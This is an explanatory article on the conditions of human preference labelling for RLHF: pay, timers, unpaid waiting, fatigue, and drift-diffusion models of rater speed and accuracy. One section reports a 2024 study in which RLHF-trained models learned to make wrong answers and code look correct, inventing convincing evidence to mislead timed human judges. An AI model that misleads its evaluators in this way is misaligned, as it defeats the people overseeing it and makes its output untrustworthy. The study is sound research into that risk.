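Projects that use clips have adopted some of the same methods. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a labelling platform and hired about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics. Most of the clips came from fixed collections, so the policy didn't change while people worked. The team showed raters five worked examples and discarded labels from anyone who did poorly on items that experts had already judged. In a trial on a driving task, the remaining labels matched the experts' 98% of the time.

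The platform also has a live mode, in which raters label whenever they like and the reward model retrains after every 50 new labels. With 200 labels, a simulated walker learned to do repeated front flips. Yuan and colleagues also tested ways of choosing pairs, using 100 crowd labels for each. Choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models scored higher than random choice on both tasks (63 against 43 and 64 against 47). These results from human raters give some support to a method with a mixed record, though each result averages only three runs.

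### People and AI judges in 2025 and 2026

Weekly batches are still common. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company as about six weeks of weekly deliveries, and says a smaller contract costs around $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and teams expect to throw out more of that data than of later batches. They hope to see the model improve by week four or five.

Labelling companies plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book raters for mathematics and coding well in advance. A team whose model isn't ready often can't postpone the work. It may have to keep buying comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in, and the labels become outdated if the team can't use them in training soon.

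AI judges have replaced people more readily for some kinds of comparison than for others. Zhong and colleagues describe an early division of labour in which a language model judged which answer was less harmful and people judged which was more helpful. Some comparisons need no judge, as in mathematics, where software can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and mark the correct one as preferred. Many teams new to the field use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of collecting any human comparisons.

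The mix at the leading companies is unknown, and Lambert says that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Besides making comparisons, people are now paid mainly to write prompts and to do tasks at the limit of what models can do. If AI judges take the quick, obvious comparisons, people will be left with more of the slow, close ones, where a lapse in attention is harder to spot.

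## Booked slots, hourly pay and task timers

With a live queue, somebody has to be at the screen while the policy is training. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had contractors sign up for slots in a spreadsheet. Contractors could start up to 10 minutes before or after the listed time for robot tasks, and up to 30 minutes for Atari games. The paper gives no reason for the difference, but the size of the runs may explain it. At four seconds per comparison, a 10-minute delay is long enough for 150 comparisons, about a fifth of the 700 in a robot run, while a 30-minute delay is long enough for 450, or 8% of the 5,500 in an Atari run.

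Atari contractors had instructions to set a timer and play the game for five minutes first, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. The advice after that was about speed. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key to record a tie and the down key for "can't tell".

With a booked slot, the team has a rater for a known stretch of training, but the rater has a reason to continue until the slot ends, however tired they are. Someone who loses concentration 40 minutes into a one-hour slot still has time for another 300 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues don't report the length of a slot. Their longest experiments took five hours, which could mean one person working all afternoon or five people working an hour each, and fatigue is much more likely to affect the labels in the first case.

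People who can stop when they like sometimes do so because they are worried about the quality of their work. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, a 2013 experiment, Mao, Kamar and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, to look for signs of planets in graphs of stars' brightness. The workers could quit at any point, up to a limit of one hour or 200 graphs. When asked why they had stopped, a significant percentage said they were worried about the quality of their work, though some may have been protecting their record on the marketplace rather than the data. A booked slot makes it awkward to stop early for either reason.

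Neither project can show how session length affects accuracy, because raters chose their own slots in 2017 and their own stopping points on MTurk. If struggling raters leave early, those still working after an hour are unusually good or keen, which makes long sessions look better than they are. A fair test would randomly assign raters to slots of, say, 30 minutes or two hours and give both groups the same mix of clips.

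### Clip length and time per item

Clip length also affects how many clips raters can judge in a given time. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, raters needed a while to understand the situation. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly in line with clip length. The team looked for the shortest clip length at which this held and settled on 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari.

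A simple model shows why this choice is sensible. Suppose a rater needs three seconds to judge a pair of clips up to 1.5 seconds long, and twice the clip's length for longer ones. These figures are invented, but the relationship between clip length and rating time follows the team's description.

| Clip length | Time per comparison | Comparisons per hour | Footage judged per hour, each side |
|---|---|---|---|
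| 0.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 10 minutes |
| 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 30 minutes |
| 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 600 | 30 minutes |

Cutting the clip from 1.5 seconds to half a second saves no time and loses two-thirds of the footage, while doubling it to three seconds halves the number of labels without adding footage. The team found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so the reward model learns more from half an hour of footage when it is split into shorter clips.

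The calculation leaves out fatigue. The 1.5-second clips require twice as many decisions an hour as the three-second ones, which raters might find more tiring, or they might find the longer clips more boring. The paper reports average judging times but doesn't compare how well raters kept up their accuracy at different clip lengths.

Other kinds of feedback take much longer per item. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples without falling off a cliff or bumping into certain blocks. A contractor watched one clip and drew a curve with the mouse to show how good the behaviour was at each moment, instead of comparing clips. In the first round, one contractor drew 500 of these sketches in eight hours, and in the second, one contractor drew 200 in two hours. The paper gives a figure of about 90 seconds per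 sketch, but its totals average 58 seconds in the first round and 36 in the second.

The first 500 sketches supplied about 20,000 reward values, or about 40 each. A brief lapse in attention could therefore spoil dozens of values, and because one person drew all the sketches in a round, nobody else's work would offset an hour of careless sketching. That person worked eight hours in total, possibly over several sittings.

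Another 20 contractors spent eight hours each exploring the environment so that the agent could learn how it worked. They were supposed to stay safe but sometimes made mistakes, which caused most of the overall unsafe behaviour in the cliff environment. Everyone earned a fixed hourly rate. Rahtz and colleagues say they hadn't tried very hard to prevent these mistakes, and suggest giving contractors an incentive to be more careful.

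### Hourly and per-task pay

Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) distinguish a flat rate for each piece of work from pay that depends on the time it takes. With a flat rate of $p$ dollars per comparison and $t$ seconds spent on each, a rater earns

$$\frac{3600\,p}{t}$$

dollars an hour. At 0.8 cents per comparison, someone who takes four seconds earns $7.20 an hour and someone who takes two seconds earns $14.40. Hourly pay removes this reward for hurrying. But it gives no reward for care either, and because the only way to earn more is to work longer, it may encourage people to continue when tired. Christiano and colleagues used the US minimum wage to estimate their labour costs, but don't say which way they paid their contractors.

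Mao and colleagues tested the effect of the pay scheme by paying people per graph, per unit of time or per planet signal marked, with rates set so that total pay was about the same. Each scheme needed its own safeguard. People had to spend at least five seconds on each graph, which kept those paid per graph from clicking straight through. They could mark at most eight signals on a graph, so those paid per signal couldn't cover it with marks. The session ended after three minutes of inactivity to stop those paid by time from earning money for doing nothing.

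The pay schemes led to significant differences in accuracy and time spent, even though none of them rewarded accuracy. Mao and colleagues concluded that an employer can use the form of pay to trade quality for speed within a fixed budget. As in preference labelling, people could do the task faster by doing it less well. Unlike most teams collecting preferences, though, the researchers knew the right answers, because they had added simulated planets to some of the graphs.

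Mao and colleagues cite a company that installed car windscreens and became 44% more productive after switching from hourly to per-piece pay. The company had a policy that discouraged careless work, and a badly fitted windscreen is fairly easy to notice. A careless comparison is much harder to spot, which matters when applying results from other kinds of work to rating.

Raising the rate may not improve the work much. In earlier experiments that Mao and colleagues review, people did more tasks when each one paid more, but did them no better. MTurk workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), however, said that higher pay and bonuses both made them put in more effort. One added that extremely high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. Raising the rate for a short batch of comparisons could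 therefore make raters work faster when the employer wanted them to work more carefully.

Paying for accuracy is more direct. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), showed people 20 pairs of images and asked whether each pair was identical. They recruited everyone through the same task and then assigned the pay schemes at random, because advertising them separately would have drawn most people to the best-paid one. Some people got 50 cents, some got $1.50, and others got 50 cents plus a dollar if they judged at least 80% of the pairs correctly. Across their experiments, accuracy bonuses improved quality on some tasks but not all. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested a £3 accuracy payment on top of a £4.50 base with 307 people labelling images, and found that clear rules and higher pay improved performance.

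A preference project could pay such bonuses on gold items, which are comparisons with known answers. It could also pay raters for agreeing with each other, but then a rater earns more by guessing the popular choice than by reporting their own. If most raters favour longer answers, the bonus would reward choosing the longer one.

In a 20-day field experiment, Ikeda and Bernstein's *Pay It Backward* found that people completed fewer tasks when paid for each one than when paid in bulk after every ten. The experiment measured output, not quality. Bulk payment may keep people working partly because someone who has done seven tasks must do three more to reach the next payment, and a tired rater could label those three poorly.

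### Unpaid waiting

Many commercial projects don't use booked slots. Fortune (2026) reports that contractors at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, have no set hours, and that some log 10 hours a week while others work 40 or more. Without set hours, a company that pays by the hour needs some way to check the hours worked. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software. The company says the software ensures that they work the hours they bill for and don't get an AI to do the judging, which it has caught some of them doing.

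Flexible hours suit many people, especially those with disabilities or children to look after, but work may not be available when they are free to do it. The 2017 contractors were told to expect short gaps when the server ran out of clips. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, 66% said they spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% said more than eight. Only 30% got paid for time when no tasks were available.

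The survey, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and its partners released in September 2025, didn't use a random sample. The organisers, a union and an advocacy group, recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with complaints. Respondents included search raters, content moderators and writers as well as people who compare AI answers. The figures therefore can't show how common unpaid waiting is in preference labelling.

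Waiting lowers the real wage. If someone works $H$ paid hours at a wage of $w$ and waits $U$ hours without pay, they earn

$$w_{\text{real}} = w \times \frac{H}{H+U}$$

for each hour at the computer. The median respondent reported $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. With eight unpaid hours on top, that comes to $11.76 an hour. Workers elsewhere have reported a larger share of unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in the Global South in which people spent 22.7 hours a week on a platform, 7.8 of them unpaid.

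The main concern for label quality is how people work when tasks finally appear. Krista Pawloski, who works on MTurk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers would leave their computers on overnight and start at 3 a.m. if a good job came up. A rater who does this starts tired and has good reason not to take a break. The news site Bianet quoted a contractor it calls Victoria, who had worked on a project for a leading AI lab. She said that the project's workforce tripled and that people took new tasks within seconds. She went from billing 20 hours a week to billing three hours in her last two weeks, while constantly refreshing the page. These are workers' accounts of their own conditions, and nobody compared the labels they made after long waits with their other labels.

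### Timers on commercial projects

Victoria also said that the client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that workers didn't get paid for tasks that ran over. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet "average estimated times", and more than half of this group said the times were often too short to do the task accurately.

Interviewees described at least three kinds of timer. For some people, the time is a target. A contractor on Google projects said a manager had told workers to get their times down or they wouldn't have a job. For others, the timer limits how much of their working time is paid. A worker at Telus, a company that supplies raters to Google, described getting five minutes to check a YouTube video that could be three hours long, and said someone who took 10 minutes would be paid for five. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned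 by Scale AI, said that on some projects a task that went over its maximum time expired and paid nothing. On one project, the worker said, they had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and earned nothing if it didn't.

The table shows someone's real hourly earnings under these rules if every task takes the time shown. Their rate is $15 an hour, with five minutes allowed per task.

| Pay rule | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
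|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, no limit | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| $1.25 per task | $18.75 | $12.50 | $7.50 |
| Hourly, first 5 minutes of each task paid | $15.00 | $12.50 | $7.50 |
| Hourly, task expires after 5 minutes | $15.00 | $0 | $0 |

A limit on paid minutes turns an hourly wage into per-task pay for any task that runs over the limit, but without the reward for finishing early. An expiry rule is harsher, because a rater who needs another minute with ten seconds left can either submit a guess and earn $1.25 or keep reading and earn nothing. Both rules put the most pressure on the longest and hardest items, so errors caused by hurry rather than fatigue would probably concentrate there.

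Raters can protect themselves by skipping tasks. More than 60% of respondents said they skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the estimated times were too short, and 33% said they did so every week. Skipping prevents a bad label from that rater, but the long items then go to whoever is willing to rush them, or get no label at all.

A short time limit can also be part of how a developer defines the job. In 2023, workers rating answers from Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. In its guidelines, Google told them to rely on what they knew or a quick web search and said a rigorous fact check wasn't necessary. One of the examples concerned the dosage of a blood pressure drug, and a rater who followed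 the instructions could still prefer a wrong dose that sounded right.

Companies have mostly responded to complaints about employment rather than to the effect of timers on labels. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarizes a Wired report on workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, and at its subcontractors. A Google spokesperson said those firms, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions and that Google audits its suppliers. GlobalLogic had not commented at the time.

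New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that Scale AI promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used software to cut or refuse pay for work that went over its time limit. Scale disputed the wage claims against it and later agreed to a $12.5 million settlement covering people who had worked for it in California, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by the law firm King & Siegel. Because the parties settled, no trial established how the timers worked or how often people lost pay.

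### Judging answers in three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately people judge AI output under a time limit. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to check answers to questions about long passages. Each reader had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and saw the passage and a model's choice with an argument for it. Ten other people, all students with programming experience, each had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

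The researchers compared output from the same models before and after RLHF. They ran RLHF on the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. For the programming model, they imitated human checking by automatically rewarding code that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and training reward | Judgement errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong output accepted, before and after RLHF |
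|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing between two answers would give an error rate of 50%, so people in the first set-up did worse than chance after the models were trained. The models had barely improved at the tasks, but had become better at making wrong output look right. For instance, the question-answering models learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence.

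Pay doesn't seem to explain the errors. A correct judgement on a question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so someone who took the full three minutes on each question could make $60 an hour if always right and $30 if always wrong. People also didn't make less effort with the trained models. They used the full three minutes per question for both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

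Three minutes was clearly too short to read a typical passage in full. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,800 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. People had to search for the relevant part or trust the model's argument. Everyone in the main experiments had the same limit for a given task, so the results don't show how many errors the timer caused. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. These groups can't serve as an untimed comparison, because they answered the questions themselves rather than judging a model's argument, and the researchers combined several people's answers into one.

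The first set-up also gives a reason to doubt that removing timers would be enough. Its reward model learned from people who were asked to do their best without a time limit, and the policy trained on it still became more misleading. The researchers used timed judgements only to measure the result. The untimed raters may still have been open to persuasion, or the reward model may have copied their judgements imperfectly.

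The study shows that the same time limit can produce very different error rates depending on the model. The programmers usually wrote a few simple tests. Wrong programs from the original model tended to fail the first one, whereas wrong programs from the trained model could pass them all. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made people rely on tests even more. A team that sets a 10-minute timer when its model makes obvious mistakes may therefore find months later that 10 minutes is no longer enough, even if its raters are just as skilled and no more tired. To find out how much extra time would help, the team could give the same items to raters with randomly assigned limits of, say, three, 10 and 30 minutes, and repeat the experiment each time the model changes.

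## How hurry and tiredness affect speed and accuracy

If a rater's accuracy falls from 88% to 73% during an afternoon, they may be rushing, or they may be too tired to judge well. The labels could look the same either way, but the time spent on each might differ. Psychologists study the link between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, which predicts how often a person chooses correctly between two options and how long they take.

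### How the model works

The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero, rises when the evidence favours clip A and falls when it favours clip B. The person chooses A if the total reaches the boundary at $a$ and B if it reaches the boundary at $-a$. On average the total moves towards the better clip's boundary at rate $m$, but noise sometimes carries it to the other boundary first.

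The rate reflects the quality of the evidence, as *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* explains, and the boundary reflects caution. With noise of a standard size, the model gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2am}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{m}\tanh(am)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as $am$ grows. Accuracy here means choosing the clip that the rater would prefer with full care, so an accuracy of 88% is a flip rate of 12%.

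The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model in another form. If $m$ is the difference between the values a rater puts on the two clips, the reward model's score difference is $2am$. Halving either the rater's caution, $a$, or their strength of preference, $m$, halves the score difference, so a reward model trained only on choices learns a mixture of the two.

### The same errors at different speeds

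Suppose a rested rater has a rate of 0.5 and a boundary of 2, with time measured in seconds. They take about three seconds per decision, close to the pace of the 2017 contractors. The table shows what happens if hurry halves the boundary or tiredness halves the rate.

| Rater | Rate $m$ | Boundary $a$ | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Hurried | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
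| Tired | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |

The hurried and tired raters make the same number of mistakes, but the hurried rater is 70% faster than the rested rater, while the tired rater is 21% slower.

Tiredness is harder to detect from decision times than hurry is. If the rate falls to zero, the rater is guessing, but their mean decision time rises only to $a^2$, or 4 units, so tiredness alone can't slow the rater in this example by more than 31%. Individual times also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.3 units when rested and 3.0 when tired. The difference in mean times would reach twice its standard error only after about 135 comparisons in each state. A rater who judges a clip every four seconds makes that many in nine minutes, but one who spends 10 minutes on each pair of answers would need more than 22 hours.

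Experiments support the link between hurry and the boundary. According to *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, instructions to be fast or accurate shift the boundary, while the difficulty of the task changes the rate. As the title states, people offered a reward became faster and more accurate. Raising the rate can produce both improvements, but lowering the boundary can't. Motivation may therefore affect the rate too, in which case boredom could change a rater's speed and accuracy in the same way as tiredness.

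### What else changes the timing

A tired rater may also become less cautious, perhaps because they want to finish. If their rate halves and their boundary drops by 10%, from 2 to 1.8, their accuracy is 71% and their mean decision time is 3.04 units, almost exactly the same as the rested rater's. Someone watching only the average time would see no change.

Research on sustained attention doesn't settle whether this happens. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in performance over time one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but more than 75 years of research haven't explained its cause. The decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

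Vigilance studies usually measure the share of events that people detect. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that this share can fall because people become worse at telling events from background, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes research that attributes much of the decline to the second cause and links it to motivation and effort. This gives reason to doubt that tiredness only lowers the rate at which evidence builds up. However, reluctance to report an event is a bias towards one answer, which differs from lowering both boundaries. The tasks also differ from preference labelling. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* describes people watching for rare events for 40 minutes or more, whereas a rater must decide on every pair.

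The evidence that practice lowers the boundary is clearer. *Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed* followed people over 20 training sessions, in which their rate rose while their boundary and non-decision time fell. Non-decision time is the part of the response time spent on things like taking in the options and pressing a key. *Stability and Change in Diffusion Model Parameters over Two Years* cites earlier studies that found similar changes in rate and boundary within a single session. One explanation is that people are too cautious when they start a new task and relax once they know it.

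These are effects of practice, so they don't show that tired people lower their boundary, but they mean that a faster rater isn't necessarily careless. If practice raises the rate by a third and lowers the boundary by a quarter, accuracy stays at 88% while mean decision time falls from 3.05 to 1.71 units. The first session of Steinborn and colleagues' arithmetic test fits this pattern.

Speed and accuracy also depend on how hard the pair is. A rested rater with a boundary of 2 takes about one unit to judge an easy pair with a rate of 2, and is right more than 99.9% of the time. The hurried rater in the table takes about as long but is wrong 27% of the time. On a hard pair with a rate of 0.25, a rested rater has exactly the same accuracy and mean time as the tired rater in the table. Average time therefore can't distinguish tired raters from the harder pairs that an improving policy produces.

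When raters compare written answers, reading takes up much of the response time. If reading adds 30 units to every comparison in the table, the hurried rater's total time is only 6% below the rested rater's, and the tired rater's is only 2% above it. A real rater in a hurry would probably skim, which saves time but leaves them with worse evidence for their decision. The simple model leaves out skimming because it treats reading time as fixed.

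The model also predicts that right and wrong answers to the same pair take equally long on average. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, note that people's errors on difficult tasks are often faster than their correct answers. One extension explains these fast errors by letting the evidence start at a random point, sometimes close to the wrong boundary. In another version, the boundary falls while the person deliberates, which makes slow answers less accurate than fast ones. A task timer might lower the boundary in this way as the deadline approaches, and a team using the simple model could mistake the effect for tiredness.

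A team also can't measure a rater's caution once and assume it will stay the same. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, people repeatedly judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The researchers measured how stable the differences between people were across sessions, on a scale where 1 is perfectly stable. The rate at which people accumulated evidence scored 0.73, and the boundary, which reflects their caution, scored 0.56.

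### Learning from response times

Researchers who train reward models use response times mainly to estimate how strongly people prefer one option. When a preference is strong, choices give little information about its strength. With a boundary of 2, a person picks the better option 98% of the time at a rate of 1 and almost always at a rate of 2. In fifty choices, the person would pick the worse option about once at the lower rate and probably never at the higher one. Mean decision time differs much more, falling from 1.93 units at the lower rate to 1.00 at the higher.

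If a choice of A counts as +1 and B as −1, the average choice divided by the mean decision time is exactly $m/a$. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this ratio to find a person's favourite option within a total time budget for their answers. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to people in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated further answers from the fitted models. Using response times as well as choices consistently reduced mistakes in identifying the favourite. Asking about close pairs did worse, even though these pairs are more informative when only choices are used, partly because people take longer to answer them.

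The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, which favours a method built on that model. Li and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers' attention can vary, which makes their response times less reliable.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to neural-network reward models. A large preference dataset may contain only one judgement of each pair, so the team has to predict the mean time with a second model. Errors in that prediction could then distort the reward model. To limit this, they train the reward model to minimise

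$$\left(Y-(T-\hat t)\,\tilde r-r\,\hat t\right)^2$$

Here $Y$ is the choice, $T$ is the observed decision time, $\hat t$ is the predicted mean time, $\tilde r$ is a rough first estimate of the score difference, and $r$ is the estimate being trained. If the first estimate is right, $\tilde r$ equals $r$ and the predicted time cancels, leaving $(Y-rT)^2$. Small errors in the predicted time therefore have little effect.

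In tests with randomly generated reward functions and 2,000 pairs, this loss reduced the mean squared error of the learned scores from 13.1 to 9.3 at a boundary of 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 at a boundary of 2.5. The improvement in picking the better option was smaller, and a simpler loss that also used response times did about as well at that. Sawarni and colleagues also reported gains with pictures from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 text-to-image examples, though a program generated the choices and response times from an existing model's scores.

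*ResponseRank* ranks a rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest, without using a fixed formula for response times, and trains the reward model to give faster ones larger score differences. Because it compares times only within a group, such as one rater's labels, differences in speed between raters don't distort the results. With simulated response times, it matched a model trained only on choices while using 61% to 83% as much data.

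Real response times were much less useful. On MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers, ranking by response time performed poorly. The researchers suggest that the recorded times included too much other work, since raters also had to say how strong each preference was and justify it. When the researchers instead ranked pairs by how well four raters agreed, the reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose by 3.0 percentage points. The method therefore seems to work when it has a good measure of preference strength, which MultiPref's response times did not provide.

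Response times may be more useful when raters have different preferences. Suppose 70% of them mildly prefer A, with a rate of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a rate of 2. At a boundary of 2, A wins about 62% of comparisons even though the average preference favours B. B's supporters answer about three times as fast, which shows how strong their preference is.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, convert each choice and its response time into an estimate of preference strength, then average the estimates. The method needs only one choice per person and no record of who made it. They tested it on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 means the estimated preferences point in exactly the right direction, the method reached about 0.998,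 against 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The gain was small because the choice-only estimate was already close. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan analysed data from the same experiment, wrongly predicted only 6% of held-out choices, and found that response times improved the predictions.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*). They proved that a simple version given only choices can remain wrong about some people, no matter how many examples it is given. Adding response times solved this problem in their theory and improved results on synthetic and real decision data.

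### When caution changes during a session

None of these methods models fatigue building up over a session. Li et al., Sawarni et al. and Sun et al. keep the boundary fixed for a given person or dataset. The 2026 study of mixed raters assumes that everyone shares one boundary, although it acknowledges that caution may vary between people and over time.

Estimates can be misleading if the method assumes a fixed boundary. In the worked example, $m/a$ is 0.25 for the rested rater, 0.5 for the hurried one and 0.125 for the tired one. The method would therefore make the hurried rater's preferences look twice as strong as before, while a reward model trained on choices alone would halve the score difference. For the tired rater, both methods would give a preference half as strong, even if the rater's considered opinion is the same.

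Echenique and colleagues worked out that when raters have different boundaries, their method's estimate falls to the lowest boundary in the group, given enough data. A minority of hurried raters can therefore determine the estimate for everyone. Under their formula, a choice that takes 3 units of time counts as a preference strength of about 0.2 if the boundary is 2. If hurried raters pull the estimate down to 1, the same choice counts as almost no preference, and the raters who took their time have little influence on the result.

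They suggest grouping the data by an observable feature, such as task type, and estimating a boundary for each group. A team could apply the same idea to periods within a session. *ResponseRank* can already group labels by session, but if a rater starts to rush halfway through, their later, faster answers would rank as their strongest preferences. Ranking within 15-minute periods would reduce this error for clips, but a rater who spends 10 minutes on each comparison would have only one label to rank.

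## Whether raters get worse as a session goes on

Researchers could test whether raters get worse during a sitting by showing them a random mix of pairs throughout, then comparing their early and late choices with the ones they make when rested. Nobody appears to have published such a study of preference labelling. The preference studies described below measured how consistent people were over time and how demanding they found the work, but not how their accuracy changed during a sitting.

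Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of labelling, and it is mixed. The largest study followed crowd workers for months and found almost no change in accuracy. Other studies found that at least some people got worse, within minutes in one and over several weeks in another.

### Crowd workers who stayed accurate for months

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million labels that MTurk workers produced for a large image dataset. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about them, and others checked whether those questions and answers were right. A task took three or four minutes and workers had at least an hour to finish it, so they were under little time pressure.

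The researchers focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours. They compared each person's accuracy at the start and end of their whole time on the job.

| Job | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
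| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy in the first two jobs is the share of a worker's contributions that a majority of other workers judged correct. In the third, it is how often the worker voted with the majority. The majority was a reasonable standard because the researchers agreed with it on 98.2% of the 1,000 items they judged themselves.

The checking job is the closest to preference labelling. People made 50 decisions in a row, and their average time per decision fell from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds, about the pace of the 2017 clip contractors. They agreed with the majority as often as before.

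People's wording also became more repetitive, a change in effort that accuracy didn't capture. The share of two-word phrases that were unique across consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. About 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions ended up using stock phrases that would fit almost any picture. These phrases still counted as correct because they were usually true.

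The study's main limitation on the question of fatigue is that Hata and colleagues tracked people over weeks or months, and each stretch of that time included the beginnings and ends of many sittings. Suppose a worker's accuracy falls steadily from 92% to 84% in every sitting and recovers overnight. It would average 88% in both the first week and the last, so a chart of the whole period would be flat. The study is good evidence against a gradual decline over months, but weak evidence about whether accuracy changes within a sitting.

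The team then tested whether workers were doing only as much as they needed to get paid. It randomly assigned 1,134 people to a strict or a lenient standard, which generally required a score of 96% or 70%, respectively, for their work to be accepted. The score was the share of the last 30 gold items that the person had got right, and only some people were shown their current score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant effect of the standard.

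The standard did affect who stayed. In the group with a strict standard and a visible score, 200 of 267 people stopped working once their score dropped below 96%. They weren't necessarily tired or careless, because a score of 96% on 30 items allows only one mistake, and someone who gets 95% of gold items right will make at least two about 45% of the time. The gold items were also very easy. One asked whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker too tired to judge close calls could still have got that right.

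Hata and colleagues found that a person's first five tasks predicted their accuracy over the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 percentage points on average. They suggest that employers could therefore use fewer gold items once they have identified the good workers. That is reasonable for detecting poor workers, but less so for detecting fatigue in a good worker in the fourth hour of a sitting.

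### Accuracy by position in a sitting

*Social Turing Tests* (Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues, 2012) measured accuracy by a profile's position in the session. People judged whether profiles on Facebook and Renren, a Chinese social network, were real or fake. Everyone saw the profiles in a random order, so the later ones were no harder on average. Crowd workers judged 10 or 12 profiles each. Experts, mostly computer science professors and graduate students, judged 50 or 100.

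Experts and crowd workers both sped up as they went along. The experts stayed accurate, but the crowd workers' accuracy tended to fall, which the researchers attributed to survey fatigue.

Fatigue seems an unlikely explanation because the task was so short. The researchers estimate elsewhere in the paper that a crowd worker can judge a profile in 20 seconds, so 12 profiles would take four minutes. The workers were paid a flat 10 or 15 cents for the whole set, which gave them a reason to hurry, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The experts, whom the researchers had chosen for the study, were probably more interested in doing it well. Hurry or boredom could easily explain the difference between the groups.

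The decline is also uncertain, because the paper gives no significance test for it. If 65% of the 418 Chinese crowd workers judged the profile at a given position correctly, the standard error would be 2.3 percentage points, so accuracy could differ by several points between positions by chance. The researchers dismissed a rise in the Chinese workers' accuracy around the tenth profile as a statistical anomaly, but chance could also explain a small fall.

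In the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each made a longer series of judgements, sorting 200 small images into ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each worker's first 100 answers with their last 100. Workers were right 94.9% of the time overall, but accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 of them. Nine of those had passed the dataset's attention checks.

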